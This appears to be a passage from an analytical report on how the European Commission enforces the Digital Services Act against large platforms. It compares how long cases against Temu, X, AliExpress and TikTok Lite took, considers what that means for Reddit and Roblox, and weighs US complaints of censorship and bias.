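As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's supervision page listed only the designations of Reddit and Roblox, with no requests for information, proceedings or preliminary findings against either company. The page covers the main enforcement activities, so informal contacts may not appear there.

Two months without a listed step is not unusual. The Commission sent Temu its first request for information four weeks after designating it, before Temu's extra duties had begun, but it had listed no step against WhatsApp more than nine months after designating it. The Commission designated Booking.com, the travel site, in April 2023 and opened proceedings against it only in October 2026.

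Other designated platforms have never faced proceedings. The Commission has listed no action against Wikipedia since designating it in 2023, and only one request for information to the image-sharing site Pinterest. Wikipedia's record is mildly encouraging for Reddit because volunteers moderate both, but it is not a reliable guide, since Reddit also sells advertising, recommends posts and lets strangers send each other private messages.

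### How long the cases take

The dates on the supervision page support the complaint that enforcement is slow. Each fine came well over a year after the Commission opened proceedings.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
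| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |

A fine does not immediately change the service. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out its plan, more than three years after the Commission opened the case. The proceedings against Meta began in spring 2024 and had produced no final decision by early November 2026, when an Instagram user who was 13 at the start would have been 15 or 16.

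If the Commission moved as fast on Roblox or Reddit as it did on Temu, a fine for a poor first risk assessment would come around the end of August 2028. The company would then need more months to agree a plan and carry it out.

Some of the delay is justified. A company has the right to see the evidence and answer it, and the Commission must consult the Board. In the Temu case, the Commission also had to have products bought and tested. If it doesn't follow the correct procedure, a court may overturn the fine, which would then protect nobody. The General Court has already annulled TikTok's supervisory fee because the Commission used the wrong procedure.

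Procedure does not fully explain why cases take so long, because the Commission can act quickly when it threatens to intervene before a case ends. In April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures over TikTok Lite, a version of the app. TikTok suspended the disputed features two days later, and its commitments became binding in August. On Roblox, this approach would suit a complaint about a specific feature that lets adults reach children much better than a broad complaint about the whole platform.

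Slow cases can also have some effect before they end. Temu says it has improved its risk assessment and user protection since 2024, and X agreed without a court ruling to open its data to researchers. But outsiders cannot easily check such claims while a case is running, and users remain exposed to whatever the company has not fixed.

### The dispute with Washington

In response to the fine on X, its owner Elon Musk accused the EU of censorship and called for the EU to be abolished, and US officials including JD Vance and Marco Rubio criticised Brussels, according to Particle.news. The US government complains that the EU uses the DSA to target American companies.

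This complaint has some merit. American organisations run more than two thirds of the 28 services on the Commission's list, so the law's heaviest duties, which apply to the largest platforms, fall mostly on American organisations. The Commission also has open cases against Meta, X and Snapchat.

The fines are evidence against that complaint. X's €120 million is about 14 per cent of the €870 million that the Commission had imposed by November 2026, and the rest fell on two Chinese marketplaces. Chinese companies could make a similar complaint with stronger figures to support it, especially as the EU also introduced a €3 customs charge in July on parcels from China worth less than €150. The Commission said it based the size of Temu's fine on the type of breach, its gravity and its duration, none of which depends on where a company comes from.

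The charge of censorship is also weak in the case of X. The Commission objected to a misleading badge, a poor archive and barriers to researchers, not to anything a user had written, and two of the three remedies would make more information public. The charge is more serious when the Commission examines how a platform handles illegal content, because a company that fears a fine may remove lawful posts to be safe.

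Reddit is more exposed to that problem than Roblox, because a case about threats or extremist posts in subreddits would quickly become an argument about free speech. It would be much harder to present a case about adults contacting children on Roblox as an attack on American values, since a Republican and a Democratic senator are investigating the company over the same issue.
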